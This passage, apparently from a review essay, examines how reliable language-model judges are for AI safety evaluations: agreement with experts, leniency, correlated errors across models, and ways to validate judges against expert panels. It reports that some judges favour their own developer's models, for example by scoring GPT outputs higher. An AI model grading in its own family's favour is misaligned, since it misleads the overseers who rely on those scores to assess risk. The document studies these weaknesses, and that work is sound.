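| Does the response break the rule? | Kappa | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The model did best on questions whose answers anyone could check against the evidence. On completeness, Sun and colleagues' experts disagreed with each other about as much as with the model. Neither comparison found much agreement, so this doesn't make the model a good judge of completeness. The model also had a slight advantage, since Sun and colleagues compared it with the average of the two experts, which varies less than either expert's ratings. *EUDAIMONIA* makes a fairer comparison, between individual people and the model, and the gap between 0.76 and 0.71 is small for a sample of 90 responses.

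Usability is the question in the table closest to uplift, and its high correlation suggests that experts can agree on it when they share a detailed scoring guide. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, ranked the responses broadly as the experts did (a rank correlation of 0.63) but scored them 18 points higher on a 100-point scale. It also scored resistance 24 points too high, so it overstated both how well the tested models resisted pressure and how dangerous they were once they complied. Jin and colleagues therefore use it only to rank models. A company that compared such scores with a fixed capability threshold could easily reach the wrong conclusion. GPT-4o-mini is small and old, and newer judges may do better. Jin and colleagues also ran a small cyber pilot, but their experts did not score it.

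When Sun and colleagues asked four models to rate the severity of web attacks, the models matched the experts' level on 35 to 55 percent of items, rated 41 to 60 percent too high, and rated only 3 to 18 percent too low. In a separate test, the same models recognized at least 95 percent of exploitable attacks but also flagged 28 to 40 percent of harmless requests. They would therefore be poor at labeling ordinary traffic, where false alarms would far outnumber real attacks.

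In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), by contrast, an automated judge missed 26 unsafe responses in a sample of 270. Two safety experts had labeled the sample with a kappa of 0.69. The paper reports the judge's miss rate as 9.6 percent, but that is a percentage of all 270 responses. Its other figures imply that about 195 responses were unsafe, so the judge missed about 13 percent of the unsafe responses. The judge also wrongly flagged about 13 percent of the safe ones.

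Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, also found models more lenient than people. Three large models from 2024 ranked responses by harmfulness. On a measure where 1 means identical rankings, pairs of models scored 0.70 to 0.79, while models and students scored 0.53 to 0.60. Since even the direction of model error varies, a company can't apply one standard correction and has to measure the error on its own kind of output.

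### Shared errors among models

Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with judges that chose the better of two responses. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

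Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. By this formula, adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above 1.8.

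Using models from different companies, as Young and Moody did, may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among frontier models, with an average correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. On pairs from a safety dataset, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 68 percent of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71 percent. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found a similar limit for clinical safety labels. The majority vote of three models had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, while the best of the three had 0.75 alone.

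Some of these shared errors may be errors in the reference labels. Suppose 4 percent of the labels are wrong and each judge independently makes a mistake on 4 percent of items. When a label is wrong, all the judges who answer correctly appear to make the same mistake. Each judge would appear about 92 percent accurate, and the apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46 even though the real ones had none. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping some labels at random barely changed their estimate, but they tested this with the ten weaker judges, whose own mistakes far outnumber any label errors.

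Models that finished training at about the same time will share an outdated picture of what other current models can do, unless they can look this up or test it. This would give them another reason to make the same mistakes when judging uplift. Asking each model to judge both a claim and its opposite can reveal some mistakes without reference labels, because a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this check misses errors that models share and repeat consistently.

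Models may also favor particular developers. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked itself second of the four models in Sun and colleagues' study, while GPT-5.6 Luna ranked it last. GPT-4o-mini scored harmful responses from GPT models 7.9 points higher than other judges did on average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other families. A company that uses its own model to grade its next one should have at least one outside judge grade the same outputs.

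### When the experts disagree

In *Intent Laundering*, a model matched the majority of three experts on 90 percent of safety labels, while pairs of experts agreed on only 82 percent. The paper concludes that the model can serve as a reliable judge, but a majority is easier to match than a single expert because it is wrong less often. If every response has a correct label, three independent experts who are each right 90 percent of the time would agree in pairs 82 percent of the time. Their majority would be right 97 percent of the time, and a fourth expert of the same quality would match it 88 percent of the time, so the model did about as well as one more expert would.

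For practicality, the same calculation predicts that a fourth expert would match the majority label 84 percent of the time, and the model matched it 94 percent of the time. The model may have been better than individual experts at predicting their majority. But one label was much more common than the other, so a model that nearly always chose that label could also have scored well.

A model can also reach high agreement with experts while only guessing on the hard cases. Suppose experts agree on 80 of 100 outputs and adjudicate the other 20. A model that matches all 80 undisputed labels and flips a coin for the rest will match about 90 of the final labels. Reporting its agreement on the disputed outputs separately would reveal the guessing. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) excluded the 34 of 300 items on which its two raters disagreed. Its judge had a kappa of 0.90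 with the consensus on 97 of the remaining items, but that figure doesn't measure how the judge handles contested ones.

Even if a model's labels matched the adjudicators' on every disputed output, that would only show that the model can predict their decisions, including their mistakes. A mismatch is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have found a mistake that the experts missed, as GPT-5 often did in the medical answers that Cecil and Freedman studied.

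A single model's label also doesn't show how divided the experts are. Running the model several times doesn't recreate the split, because the runs share training and tendencies. A company could have the model predict the share of experts who would choose each label, then compare the predictions with the experts' actual votes.

A company could test whether a model can replace one member of a panel by setting each expert aside in turn and comparing both that expert's labels and the model's with the majority label of the others. If the model agrees with the majority as often as the experts do, it can reasonably take over one vote on that kind of output. Replacing the whole panel would need stronger evidence, since several models may provide little more information than one.
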